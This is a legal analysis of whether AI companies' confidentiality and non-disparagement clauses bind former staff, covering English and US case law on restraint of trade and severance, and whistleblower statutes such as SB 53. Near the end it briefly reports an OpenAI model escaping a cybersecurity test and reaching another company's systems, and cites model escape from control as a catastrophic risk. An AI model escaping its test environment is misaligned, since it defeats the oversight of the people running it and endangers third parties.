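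A settlement also cannot always stop people from helping in someone else's case. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Commonwealth of Australia v Sanofi (formerly Sanofi-Aventis)* (2017), a settlement barred some of the parties from voluntarily helping another litigant by waiving legal privilege or releasing people from duties of confidence. The court held the clause partly unenforceable because it tended to interfere with the administration of justice.

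#### On leaving for money

An employee who leaves in return for a payment may have no dispute to settle. Van Onselen's deed was of this kind, and the result shows that a court may hold someone to such a bargain. He had a solicitor, a payment and a matching promise from Ten. Fraser and Kovacs describe non-disparagement clauses as almost universal in Australian redundancy deeds, so an English company could also argue that they are an accepted part of commercial life and fall outside the doctrine.

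But a court can refuse to enforce a promise of silence even when the promisor got something in return, as it did in *Neville*, where the magazine's debt was reduced. OpenAI's 2024 exit agreement looks weaker than Ten's deed, because it threatened to take away equity that employees had already earned.

An employee who loses may still avoid an injunction. Hammerschlag declared that van Onselen had broken his promise and ordered him to pay Ten's costs, but treated the article as "a one-off mistake" that van Onselen was unlikely to repeat. According to JD Supra, van Onselen's barrister had told the court that his client would abide by its ruling. A researcher who intends to keep warning the public could not offer that reassurance.

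#### On being hired

A lifelong non-disparagement clause is hardest for a company to justify in an employment contract. When the contract is signed, there is no dispute to end, and neither side knows what the employee may later need to say. She usually gets the job and its salary in return, but nothing specifically for her silence. Fraser and Kovacs call these clauses more controversial in employment contracts than in exit deeds, which makes it harder to argue that they are accepted and normal there.

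The company does have one reason to ask for the promise at this stage, because an employee who leaves on bad terms may refuse to sign anything and the company cannot make her. This reason does not explain why the promise must last for life or cover true statements.

### The specimen clause and DeepMind's ban

Clause 2 of the specimen contract forbids an employee to make "any true or false statement that disparages the Company" at any time. Suppose an employee signed it on joining the company in England and later left to work for an independent evaluator. She would have a reasonable chance of persuading a court that the clause restrains her trade. *Neville* would be her best authority. The company would then have to justify the clause, and would probably fail, because it covers private as well as public statements on any subject, even true ones, for the rest of her life.

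An engineer who left to work on electricity grids would probably fail at the first stage, because a court following *van Onselen* would find no restraint of trade. She would then have to rely on section 12. If she accused the company of releasing a dangerous model, and could support the accusation without revealing secrets, a judge would have good reasons to refuse an injunction. The company might well win if she only wanted to call her old manager incompetent, because the public interest would be slight.

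In New York, either woman could argue that clause 2 is a restrictive covenant, but she would need better authority than Denson produced. The vagueness argument would not help much, because the clause protects only one company. In California, the evaluator could invoke the state's ban on restraints on a person's profession, but the engineer would again struggle to show that the clause restricted hers.

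Google DeepMind's ban reportedly prohibits staff from ever sharing negative opinions about the company. It apparently does not mention true statements, but this would make little difference in court. Ten's clause exempted true statements only if they concerned that one lawsuit, and Hammerschlag found no exception for fair comment. Many staff signed the ban as a condition of employment, which makes Google's position much weaker than Ten's. A safety researcher who had moved into independent evaluation would have a good chance of defeating the ban as a restraint of trade.

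Sofia Liguori, who worked on electricity grids, would have had a weaker argument of that kind. But her criticism of Google's military contracts would have been easier to defend under Article 10, because courts give special protection to political speech. Sharp repeated that principle in *Mionis*, even though she enforced the newspaper's promise. Google would have had no legally advised settlement to support its case, and it would have had to persuade a judge that protecting its reputation justified silencing a former engineer on a question of public policy.

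## Striking out words to save a clause

When a clause is too wide, the company can ask the court to delete the excessive part and enforce the rest. Lawyers call this severance, and the outcome of *Tillman* depended on it. Tillman's former employer accepted that, if the word "interested" covered shareholdings, the whole non-compete was void unless the court could delete the excessive words. The Supreme Court deleted them, so Tillman lost.

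Severance could undo much of what a former AI researcher gains by challenging a confidentiality or non-disparagement clause. If judges cut every excessive clause back to the widest version the law allows, a company would lose very little by starting with a lifelong ban on disclosing or criticizing anything.

### Why English judges became reluctant

English courts once readily severed restraints, striking out the invalid part and enforcing the rest. Lord Wilson described a case from 1726 in which an apprentice had promised a Drury Lane draper not to trade within half a mile of the draper's house, or of any house the draper later moved to. The second part could have applied anywhere in the kingdom, but the courts enforced the first part and made the apprentice pay £100.

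Judicial attitudes changed in 1913, when the House of Lords decided *Mason v Provident Clothing*. Lord Moulton objected to an employer demanding a deliberately excessive covenant and then relying on judges to work out the most he could lawfully have asked for. He thought these covenants got their real force from "the terror and expense of litigation". The decision did not depend on his remarks and none of the other judges endorsed them, but the Court of Appeal based a rule on them in *Attwood v Lamont* (1920).

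Attwood ran an outfitter's business in Kidderminster. Lamont, a cutter in its tailoring department, had promised never to trade within ten miles as a tailor, dressmaker, draper, milliner, hatter, haberdasher or outfitter. A lower court was willing to strike out every trade except tailoring, but the Court of Appeal refused. Under its rule, a court could sever a clause only if it was really several covenants and the part to be removed was trivial or technical.

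Later judges struggled to apply this rule. In 1927 a court struck two areas of Birmingham from a tailor's covenant and enforced the ban on working in a third. The Court of Appeal did much the same with the covenant of an estate agent in Devon in 1966. Nobody could satisfactorily explain why a list of places was several covenants when a list of trades was only one. The Court of Appeal dropped the requirement that the deleted part be trivial in the 1970s, and the Supreme Court overruled *Attwood* in *Tillman*.

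### The conditions in *Tillman*

An English court will now delete part of a restraint on three conditions:

1. It can remove the words without adding to or changing those that remain. This is the blue pencil test.
2. The party enforcing the rest of the contract has still given consideration, meaning something in return for the other side's promise.
3. The deletion makes no major change to what the contract's restraints, taken together, stop the employee from doing after she leaves.

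The blue pencil test can work arbitrarily, as Wilson admitted. A court can strike "or within 100 miles" from a promise not to trade "in Birmingham or within 100 miles", but it cannot save a promise not to trade "within 100 miles of Birmingham" this way, although the two promises cover almost the same area. Wilson kept the test as a brake on employers, who usually write these contracts. He thought that only legislation could give courts a power to rewrite restraints, as it has in New Zealand.

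The requirement of consideration hardly matters when the employer asks for the deletion, because the employee keeps everything the employer gave her in return for her promise. The requirement comes from cases in which the employee asked for it. In *Sadler v Imperial Life* (1988), an insurance agent was entitled to commission after he left, unless he went to work for another insurer. When he did, the company stopped paying, but the court struck out the condition and left him entitled to the commission.

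A researcher who lost her equity for criticising her former employer could try the same argument, asking the court to strike out the forfeiture and leave the equity. Wilson noted that the reasons for distrusting severance do not apply when an employee asks for it. But she would first have to show that the forfeiture was an unreasonable restraint of trade, which is harder when the condition concerns what she says rather than where she works.

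Wilson called the third condition the crucial one, and the employer must prove that it is met. The court looks at the legal effect of the restraints, not at how much they matter to the particular employee. In *Tillman*, deleting "or interested" allowed the employee to hold shares in competitors, but the clause still barred her from working for them, so the change was not major. The six-month restraint had ended almost two years earlier, but the court formally restored the injunction without those words.

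But he also criticised employers who leave the unreasonable parts of their covenants for others to clear up, borrowing the phrase "legal litter" from an earlier judgment, *Freshasia Foods v Lu* (2018). He wrote that the company should win but that "there might be a sting in the tail", and he invited both sides to make submissions on the costs of all three hearings. *Tillman* is therefore not authority that an employer must pay the legal costs of having its own clause corrected, but a former employee can cite the judgment when she asks the court to order this.

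### How much a court will delete

In *P14*, the High Court applied the third condition to a confidentiality clause. The contract's definition listed trade secrets separately from the merely confidential information that made the clause too wide, so Cavanagh could have struck out the latter. He acknowledged that *Tillman* had made severance easier, but held that narrowing the clause from all confidential information to trade secrets alone would be a major change.

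Cavanagh's reasoning takes up only a few sentences, and a company could dispute it. The condition concerns the combined effect of all the restraints, and the deletion would not have affected three other covenants in P14's contract, which kept Mahon from competing for six months. But the confidentiality clause lasted for life, so for most of that time it would have been the only restraint left. Limiting it to trade secrets would have almost completely changed what Mahon had to keep secret. On that view Cavanagh was right, and his ruling is more damaging to an AI company whose contract has no non-compete.

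The Court of Appeal's *Boydell v NZP Ltd & Anr* (2023) is more helpful to employers. NZP makes pharmaceutical ingredients from animal bile. Alan Boydell, who ran its speciality product sales, left to head a competitor's bile acid business. His contract barred him for a year from helping any business that competed with NZP or with any other company in its group. One of those companies made nasal sprays, so Boydell argued that the clause would stop him working even for a chain of chemists such as Boots. The High Court judge struck out the references to the other companies, along with some minor items, and granted an injunction until trial.

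The Court of Appeal upheld the deletions. Lord Justice Bean was confident that if anyone had asked the parties at the time whether Boydell would be free to work for Boots, both would have said "of course he would". The clause was mainly about the specialised bile business, and the deletions left that part intact. This distinguishes the case from *P14*, where the deletion would have removed most of what the clause covered.

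*Boydell* was also an interim ruling. Boydell had to show that the clause was plainly unenforceable. Bean held only that the judge was entitled to sever it "at least at the interim injunction stage", so a judge at trial could have disagreed.

Courts have been less willing to strike out words in several cases since. In *Kau Media*, Hyam wrote that he would have refused to sever either covenant if he had needed to decide the point. One lasted 12 months, and he suggested that three or six might have been enough, but a court cannot turn 12 months into six by deleting words.

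The tailoring company in *Tom James* had the same difficulty in November 2025. The High Court accepted that it could delete the words "or intends to be", which extended the salesman's non-compete to businesses that were only planning to compete. This did not save the clause, because its 12-month duration alone made it unenforceable, and it also covered too many jobs and businesses.

In June 2026 a builders' merchant failed to enforce a six-month non-compete clause, even though it had proposed deleting parts of it. The Solicitors Journal's *Huws Gray v Gentleman* explains that even with those deletions, the clause would have kept an area sales manager from taking any job with a national competitor, including one in human resources at its head office in Hull. The merchant also had covenants protecting its customers, but had left the key definitions blank. Fuller and Larter (2026) conclude in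 *High Court finds six month non-compete covenant unreasonably wide* that a court will not rescue an employer from this kind of mistake.

The merchant's contract had an exception that let the manager do work unrelated to any area in which the company had developed confidential information. But the company had developed such information in every area, so the exception allowed him nothing. An AI company would have the same problem if it let former staff discuss anything except confidential information, but defined that term as everything about the company.

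### Taking the pencil to the specimen contract

Two deletions would make the specimen contract look much more reasonable:

- Clause 1, without "business, research, products, finances or", becomes "The Employee shall not at any time disclose any information about the Company's trade secrets."
- Clause 2, without "true or", becomes "The Employee shall not at any time make any false statement that disparages the Company."

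Both sentences are good English and neither needs any new words, so both pass the blue pencil test.

#### Clause 1

An English court that followed Cavanagh's decision in *P14* would refuse to shorten clause 1 to cover only trade secrets. The original clause covered every fact about the company, so this would be an even bigger change than the one he rejected.

The remaining words might also be too wide. "Any information about" a trade secret could include the fact that the company has one. A researcher would be giving information about a trade secret, without revealing it, if she said that her old laboratory relied on an unpublished safety technique that its own staff distrusted. The court could also cross out "any information about", leaving a ban on disclosing "the Company's trade secrets", but that would take the clause even further from the original.

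The dispute matters because of clause 4, under which an employee forfeits her equity "on any breach". If a shortened clause 1 survives, disclosing a trade secret breaches it and the company can claim the equity. If clause 1 is void, she still has an implied duty to keep trade secrets, but the contract does not mention that duty, so the company has to argue that clause 4 also applies to a breach of it. A researcher accused of revealing the test results of an unreleased model therefore has a good reason to oppose even a sensible deletion.

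#### Clause 2

Deleting "true or" from clause 2 would probably also be a major change. An honest critic tries not to say anything false, so she could then say most of what the clause had forbidden.

If a court allowed the deletion, the remaining clause would give the company little more than defamation law already does, but the difference could still hurt a researcher who made an honest mistake. A company that sues for defamation in England must show that the statement has caused or is likely to cause it serious financial loss, and the defendant may have a defence if she reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest. Neither rule applies to a claim for breach of contract.

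Few companies would write "true or false" into a clause. A more typical clause forbids the employee to disparage the company, and Google DeepMind's reportedly forbids negative opinions. A court could not limit either to false statements by crossing words out. As with the two promises about Birmingham, the result depends on how the clause is worded. The specimen clause is easier to repair than DeepMind's because it covers true statements in separate words, which a court can cross out.

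#### What deletion cannot do

Crossing out "at any time" would not shorten either ban, because a promise with no end date still lasts indefinitely. To limit either ban to two years, the court would have to write that limit into the clause.

For the same reason, a judge cannot create an exemption for reports to regulators by deleting words. An exemption needs words specifying who may receive a report and what it may contain, and the specimen has none. Whistleblowing statutes can void a clause to the extent that it blocks certain reports, but a judge can apply them without striking any words.

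Clause 3, which forbids the employee to mention the agreement, contains no narrower promise that a court could keep by striking out words. If the clause is an unreasonable restraint, the court would have to remove all of it. That would not automatically affect the other clauses, because each would still make sense without it. Likewise, a researcher who defeats her non-disparagement clause may still be bound by her confidentiality clause.

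### The American approaches

American courts have a wider range of powers. Their judges also use the term "blue pencil" more loosely, sometimes for any narrowing of a clause, even if it means adding words.

#### No severance, or deletion only

Wisconsin has the strictest rule. Its statute voids an unreasonable restraint completely, even the part that would have been reasonable on its own. The state's Supreme Court softened this slightly in *Star Direct v Dal Pra* (2009), where it found a salesman's non-compete void but enforced his separate promises about customers and confidential information, because each could stand alone. Clause 1 of the specimen is a single promise covering a list of subjects, so all of it would fail if it were unreasonable. A company that had protected its trade secrets in a separate clause might still be able to enforce that clause.

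Indiana follows a strict blue pencil rule much like England's, but without the concern about major changes. In *Heraeus Medical v Zimmer* (2019), a former manager at a medical device company had promised not to recruit any of its employees. This was too broad, since it covered staff who knew nothing of value to a competitor. A lower court saved the promise by adding words that limited it to employees in whom the company had a legitimate interest. The state's Supreme Court reversed, explaining that courts may delete words but not add them. An Indiana judge could therefore strike words from clause 1 to limit it to trade secrets, but could not add an exception for safety concerns to clause 2.

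#### New York's condition of good faith

Other states let courts rewrite an excessive restraint or enforce only part of it, a power called reformation. New York's leading case is again *BDO Seidman*, in which the accounting firm could charge Hirshberg for some of the clients he took but not for others. The court allowed this because the firm had acted in good faith. Under its rule, an employer must show that it did not overreach or use its bargaining power coercively, and that it was honestly trying to protect a legitimate interest.

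Hirshberg signed his agreement when he was promoted to a position just below partner, not as a condition of being hired, and the court saw no sign that the firm knew the clause was too broad. An AI company that gives every new employee the same lifelong ban on criticism would find it harder to meet this standard, and harder still if it had publicly conceded that the ban was a mistake and then tried to enforce a narrower version. That admission would not prove, however, that the company acted in bad faith when the employee signed.

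In *Denson*, the Trump campaign also asked the court to narrow its non-disclosure and non-disparagement clauses, arguing that some campaign information deserved protection. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York refused for three reasons. First, courts usually narrow a restraint by reducing its duration or territory, but these clauses needed wholesale redrafting. Second, the campaign had repeatedly used them to suppress speech it disliked, which showed that it was not acting in good faith to protect the interests it claimed. Third, the campaign was resisting Denson's request for a ruling that the clauses were invalid, rather than seeking an injunction on narrower terms.

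The last of these reasons suggests that an employee may do better to sue before the company asks for an injunction. It is also the weakest reason, because New York's highest court enforced part of the agreement in *BDO Seidman* even though the firm was claiming money, not an injunction.

The ruling on good faith is more useful to AI staff. Most companies have not sued their critics as the campaign did, but a company that had threatened former researchers over harmless criticism would struggle to present itself as carefully protecting trade secrets.

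#### Delaware and California

Many American companies are incorporated in Delaware and choose its law for their equity agreements. Delaware judges may narrow an excessive covenant, but in recent years they have often declined to. In *Kodiak v Adams* (2022), a company that owned several building supply businesses had bought a maker of roof trusses. Adams, who worked for the truss maker and sold his shares in the deal, had promised not to compete with it or with the buyer's other businesses. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, held that the buyer could protect only the business it had bought, and refused to narrow the promise to that business.

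*Sunder Energy v Jackson* resembles the situation at the AI companies more closely, because the restraints came with equity. Jackson, a senior figure at a company selling solar panels, had accepted a non-compete that lasted as long as he held his equity and for two years afterwards. The Court of Chancery refused to enforce it or to rewrite it, reasoning that employers would have little reason to draft fair clauses if judges always rewrote the unfair ones. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that refusal in December 2024.

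Neither case abolished the power. Delaware judges remain more willing to narrow a covenant that the parties negotiated specifically and as equals, but few employees negotiate that way. According to Mondaq's *Delaware courts reject novel attempt to avoid reasonableness review of restrictive covenants*, the state's Supreme Court confirmed in February 2026 that a covenant restraining competition must be reasonable even if the employer asks for money instead of an injunction.

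In *Kolani v Gluska* (1998), an employer asked a California appeal court to treat its plainly void non-compete as a ban on stealing trade secrets. The court refused, partly because many employees would obey an illegal clause without consulting a lawyer. A California court could refuse for the same reason to narrow a confidentiality clause that was really a non-compete under *Brown*.

### Who gains when courts repair clauses

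Lord Moulton's objection has lasted because a company risks nothing in court by asking for too much if it can still enforce the lawful minimum. It also benefits from everyone who obeys the clause as written. Wilson agreed that most new employees were no more able in 2019 than in 1913 to refuse such terms or defend a lawsuit over them.

The objection is particularly strong for promises of silence. An employee who wants to join a competitor has a job offer, and sometimes a new employer willing to pay her lawyers. A researcher who wants to warn the public usually has neither, so she is less likely to test the clause. While she stays silent, the possibility that a judge might later strike out part of it doesn't help her.

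On the other hand, an employer that made a small drafting error can lose protection it really needs, as *Freshasia* acknowledged. An important employee can do serious damage by leaving, and voiding a whole covenant over an insignificant phrase punishes the company out of proportion to its fault. Without severance, for example, the words about shares would have freed Tillman to work for a competitor.

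That argument is weaker for confidentiality clauses. An employer that loses its non-compete may have no other way to keep an employee from joining a rival, but one that loses its confidentiality clause can still rely on the implied duty, as P14 did. An employer that loses its non-disparagement clause can still sue for defamation.

The implied duty might not cover dangerous technical information, which would leave a real gap. But clause 1 does not mention such information, so deleting words from it could not produce a clause aimed at that information, though the company could have written one.

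Texas has tried to address both concerns in its non-compete statute. Courts there must reform an unreasonable covenant, but the employer cannot recover damages for anything the employee did before the covenant was reformed. If the employer knew from the start that the covenant was unreasonable and tried to enforce it further than necessary, the employee can recover her legal costs. A similar rule for promises of silence would protect real secrets and give employers less reason to write overbroad clauses, but it would do little for an employee who is too afraid to test the clause.

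### "To the extent permitted by law"

Many employers try to settle the matter in the contract. Some contracts state that the employee accepts every restraint as reasonable, or that the court must modify any clause that goes too far. Others require silence only "to the extent permitted by law".

English judges give the first two kinds little weight. Boydell's contract stated that his obligations were reasonable and that the parties wanted them to operate "to the maximum extent". Bean said such clauses are "rarely worth the paper they used to be written on", and NZP's barrister did not rely on this one. Tillman's contract provided for any invalid restriction to be modified, but Wilson used that only as evidence that the restraint of trade doctrine applied, and decided severance under the general law. Cavanagh thought that a similar clause in P14's contract was probably redundant after *Tillman*.

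American courts that may only delete words take the same view. In *Heraeus*, the Indiana Supreme Court refused to add words to the covenant even though the contract expressly authorised the court to modify it, because the parties could not give a court a power it did not have in law.

"To the extent permitted by law" is a slightly better attempt, because it forms part of the promise itself. A company could argue that the employee never promised anything unlawful, so the clause needs no repair. But the court would still have to decide what she did promise. A lawful version of clause 1 might cover trade secrets for ever, or certain research results for two years, or both, and to choose between them the court would have to write the clause for the company. In *Davies v Davies* (1887), the Court of Appeal held that a retiring partner's agreement to withdraw from the trade "so far as the law allows"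 was too vague to enforce.

The Trump campaign's contract also contained the phrase, but only in the provision where Denson consented in advance to an injunction. The court did not discuss it, so *Denson* does not settle what effect the phrase would have in a confidentiality clause. Gardephe's main complaint would still apply, because an employee could not learn from the phrase what she may say.

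The phrase protects reports to regulators only where a statute already protects them, and a researcher who does not know about the statute will not learn about it from the contract.

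## Reports to regulators

Clause 1 of the specimen contract forbids a safety researcher from telling a regulator about a dangerous model. In Britain she can often ignore that ban without arguing restraint of trade, because a statute voids it if her report meets certain conditions. American statutes give patchier protection. A lawyer would check the whistleblowing legislation first, then turn to the common law for the people and disclosures it doesn't cover.

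### What a British worker may report

Under Part IVA of the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker makes a protected disclosure if she gives information of a listed kind to a recipient the Act allows. The list in section 43B covers crimes, breaches of legal obligations, miscarriages of justice, dangers to anyone's health or safety, damage to the environment and the deliberate concealment of any of these. She must reasonably believe, even if she is wrong, that her information tends to show one of them and that disclosing it is in the public interest.

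Danger to health or safety is the ground for disclosure that matters most to AI staff, because it applies even if the employer has broken no law. The *Right to Warn* letter complained that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal conduct. That was a fair description of most American law, but not of the British Act.

The Act gives less protection to predictions. The information must tend to show that someone's health or safety "has been, is being or is likely to be endangered". In *Kraus v Penna* (2003), a case about whether an employer would break a legal obligation, the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "likely" means more probable than not. Many AI safety warnings concern a disaster that the researcher herself thinks improbable, so the company could argue that it is not "likely". She could answer that people need only be likely to be endangered, not likely to be hurt. Someone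 who lives below a badly built dam is in danger even in the years when it holds. Her reading is better, but she would be safer reporting a model that already gives people working instructions for a weapon than forecasting what the next model might do.

She also has to disclose facts. The Court of Appeal held in *Kilraine v Wandsworth* (2018) that a statement needs enough facts to tend to show one of the listed failures. "The company is reckless" would not qualify, but "managers stopped a ten-day test after two days" might, if she explained why the test mattered to safety. A non-disparagement clause can therefore still cover criticism that lacks such facts, even if she sends it to a regulator.

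She should have little trouble meeting the public interest test. The government's April 2026 guidance, *Whistleblowing*, lists four factors that a tribunal may consider: how many people the wrongdoing affects, how important the affected interests are, whether the employer acted deliberately, and who the employer is. Most of these favour her if she has evidence that one of the world's largest companies has released a dangerous product. But a disclosure does not qualify if the worker commits a crime by making it, for example under the Official Secrets Act, which could matter to staff who work on classified military contracts.

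### Who may receive the report

The Act makes it easiest for a worker to report to her employer, and she may also tell a lawyer when seeking legal advice. If she goes to a prescribed person (a regulator or other body on an official list), she must also reasonably believe that the matter falls within that body's remit and that what she says is substantially true.

#### The missing AI regulator

The list in *The Public Interest Disclosure (Prescribed Persons) Order 2014* included no body responsible for AI safety as of April 2026. It omitted both the AI Security Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI for the British government, and the minister in charge of the institute's department. The government added several bodies on 2 June 2026, according to the update history of its *Whistleblowing* list. The Security Industry Authority, which regulates the private security industry, announced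 in *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026) that it was one of them. The update history does not name the new bodies, so a researcher who wants to approach the institute would need to check the current list first.

The institute would be an unusual addition because it is a research organisation, while most prescribed persons have powers to regulate or investigate. Companies voluntarily let the government test their models. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported in August that the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended this system but would not rule out legislation.

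A researcher may therefore have to fit her concern into another body's remit. The Health and Safety Executive and local authorities cover dangers to the public that arise from people's work. Local councils usually enforce health and safety law in offices, so on a literal reading, a warning about a model built in a London office would go to a borough council, which probably employs no one who can assess it. The health secretary's remit includes protecting the public from disease and other dangers to health, which might cover a model that helps people make pathogens. Ofcom, the communications regulator, covers services regulated under the Online Safety Act.

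Members of Parliament are probably the best choice. The Order lets a member of the House of Commons receive a report on "any matter specified in this column", meaning anything within the remit of any other body on the list, so the researcher does not have to guess whether her evidence belongs with the council or the health secretary. An MP can also question ministers about the evidence, but has no power to inspect a laboratory and may not understand what she reports.

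An AI company could fill this gap itself. Under section 43C, a worker who reports to an outsider through a procedure her employer has authorised is treated as having reported to the employer. If Google adopted a procedure that let staff take safety concerns to the AI Security Institute, their reports would only have to meet the Act's least demanding conditions for protection, whether or not the institute was a prescribed person.

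#### Newspapers and the public

The Act also protects some disclosures to anyone else, including a journalist, on stricter conditions. The worker must reasonably believe that her information is substantially true, she must not act for personal gain, and the disclosure must be reasonable in all the circumstances. Under section 43G, she must also meet one of three further conditions:

- She has already given substantially the same information to her employer or a prescribed person.
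- She reasonably believes that her employer will punish her if she reports to either of them.
- There is no relevant prescribed person, and she reasonably believes that reporting to her employer would lead to the concealment or destruction of evidence.

Section 43H drops these further conditions if the failure is "exceptionally serious", a term the Act does not define. A model that could help someone kill thousands of people ought to qualify if the evidence is good. The *Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998*, which introduced these rules, requires a court deciding whether the disclosure was reasonable to pay particular attention to who received it. A researcher who briefed a specialist journalist and held back the technical details would have a stronger case than one who posted everything online. The 1998 version also required good faith, which allowed employers to attack a whistleblower's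 motives. Parliament dropped that requirement in 2013, so a researcher who opposes her employer's politics can still make a protected disclosure, though a tribunal may reduce her compensation if she acted in bad faith.

A researcher who had warned her managers and received no answer would have a reasonable case for going to the press, but she would not know whether a tribunal agreed until after she had spoken.

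### What section 43J does to a contract

Section 43J of the *Employment Rights Act 1996* voids any provision so far as it "purports to preclude" a worker from making a protected disclosure. It applies to any agreement between a worker and her employer, including a settlement. The Act's definition of a worker includes someone whose job has ended, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal held in *Onyango v Berkeley* (2013) that a disclosure made after the job ended can be protected.

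The first three clauses of the specimen contract could not stop a former researcher from making a protected disclosure to an MP. She would not forfeit any equity under clause 4 either, because it applies only "on any breach", and she cannot breach a void promise. The company might try to avoid this by rewriting clause 4 so that contact with a regulator triggered the forfeiture directly. It would then have to argue that taking away her equity did not "preclude" her from reporting, and a court should reject that argument. The Act separately forbids an employer to punish a worker for making a protected disclosure.

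Section 43J does not affect the rest of the contract. If she repeated the same information on a podcast, she would have to meet the stricter conditions for public disclosure or find another defence. The section also does not require the employer to tell her about her rights. P14's contract mentioned protected disclosures, which may have informed Mahon of his right to make them, but it gave him no rights beyond those the Act already guaranteed.

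### British reform of NDAs

Parliament has recently restricted NDAs, but for reasons unrelated to AI safety. The Employment Rights Act 2025 added sexual harassment to the list in section 43B from 6 April 2026, according to the government factsheet *Strengthening protections for whistleblowers*. It also created section 202A, which voids any agreement that prevents a worker from making allegations about harassment or discrimination, or about how the employer responded. According to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*, this section was expected to take effect in 2027 and would not apply to existing agreements.

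On 24 November 2026 Andy Burnham brought the changes on harassment forward to January. *Prime Minister calls time on abusers hiding in plain sight* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says victims of crime will be free to speak to anyone, including the media, even if they have signed an NDA. Employers will not be able to use new agreements with workers to silence people who experience or witness harassment at work. The announcement does not mention AI or dangers to the public.

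An arbitration ruling bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive, from discussing her own memoir. She urged Burnham to extend the UK's NDA ban to existing agreements and argued that AI insiders need protection too, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams Urges Burnham to Make UK NDA Ban Retrospective* (2026), which cites *The Guardian*.

Section 202A would be a useful model for such a law. Its protection depends on what the worker says, whereas section 43J's also depends on whom she tells. If Parliament extended the same protection to disclosures about serious dangers to the public, a researcher could speak to a newspaper without having to meet the conditions in sections 43G and 43H. But Parliament would probably have to exclude trade secrets and dangerous technical details, because a researcher may know how to build or attack a valuable system, while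 a harassment victim mostly describes her own experience.

### The American statutes

No single federal statute protects all whistleblowers at private companies. An American researcher's legal protection depends on where she works, what her job is and what kind of wrongdoing she reports.

#### Securities law

Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible breach of securities law to the SEC, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement or threatening to do so. The SEC can penalise a company simply for having such an agreement. In an article on OpenAI's exit papers, Whistleblower Network News noted that the SEC had recently levied record fines under the rule and had fined at least one privately held company. A whistleblower can complain anonymously through a lawyer and may receive 10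 to 30 per cent of the penalty if the penalty exceeds $1 million.

The complaint about OpenAI that became public in July 2024 relied on this rule. According to the complaint, OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities and to give up their right to whistleblower awards. The non-disparagement terms also allegedly had no exception for reports to the SEC. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. Such a policy would not necessarily have helped the company, because an employee who reads a contract requiring consent may never consult the policy.

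Rule 21F-17 does little for a researcher whose concern has nothing to do with investors. A company does not break securities law just by building a dangerous model, though it can by misleading investors about the danger. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act has a similar limit. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, the Act may protect staff at publicly traded companies, which would include Google's parent, but only if they report shareholder fraud or breaches of securities rules.

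#### Trade secrets

A researcher may need to show officials a trade secret to support her claim. Under 18 USC 1833(b), part of the Defend Trade Secrets Act, she is immune from liability under trade secret law if she discloses the secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Contractors and consultants have the same immunity. An employer cannot recover exemplary damages or legal fees from the employee under the Act if its confidentiality agreement does not mention the immunity, and the specimen contract does not mention it.

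Whistleblower Network News says the Act permits anyone to disclose a trade secret in confidence to a law enforcement or regulatory agency. This description omits the condition that the disclosure concern a suspected violation of law, so a researcher who shows officials test results from a dangerous but legal model might not be protected. The immunity also covers only liability under trade secret law, so the company could argue that it may still sue her for breach of contract.

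#### California's SB 53

California's general whistleblower statute protects employees who report violations of law to the government or to their managers. SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, added protection for some people who work on AI safety. The law applies only to developers of the largest models, meaning companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 computing operations (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

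The whistleblowing rules cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A company may not make or enforce a contract that prevents them from telling the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger resulting from a "catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must also happen in one of several listed ways: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime committed by the model without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from control. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends dropping such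 lists, since nobody can be sure how an AI disaster will happen.

SB 53 protects reports that a company has broken the Act's own rules, as well as safety disclosures above the catastrophic threshold. The largest developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a company promises certain tests in its framework and its managers cut them short, a safety researcher can report the breach to the attorney general without showing that anyone might die. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes the Act too narrowly, as protecting safety disclosures only above the catastrophic threshold.

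Unlike the restraint of trade doctrine, SB 53 makes it unlawful merely to impose a contract that blocks these reports. But a DeepMind researcher employed in London would have trouble relying on a California employment statute.

#### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali and colleagues. Neither had become law by August, and any bill that Congress has not passed when its current term ends in January 2027 will lapse.

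The bill would protect an employee who reports a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if the company has broken no law. It would also cover reports of breaches of federal law and of security flaws that could let a foreign country steal a model's weights. The bill's wording resembles a long-standing standard for federal employees, and Sayidali and colleagues argue that courts have not required a catastrophe before such an employee may speak. A risk to 20 people could meet the bill's test but not SB 53's threshold for catastrophic risk.

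The bill would bar contracts that force employees to take these disputes to arbitration. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a summary of the bill, adds that staff could share trade secrets with oversight bodies despite their contracts, but could not disclose them publicly. If the Department of Labor did not decide a complaint within 180 days, the employee could take it to federal court.

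### Who is left out

Sayidali and colleagues give a good example of a danger that might not involve illegal conduct. In July 2026 an OpenAI model escaped from a cybersecurity test and reached the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It is unclear whether American law would have protected an employee who foresaw this and warned a government agency. The harm would probably have fallen below SB 53's catastrophic threshold, and most state laws protect only reports of illegal conduct, though New York's also protects reports of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

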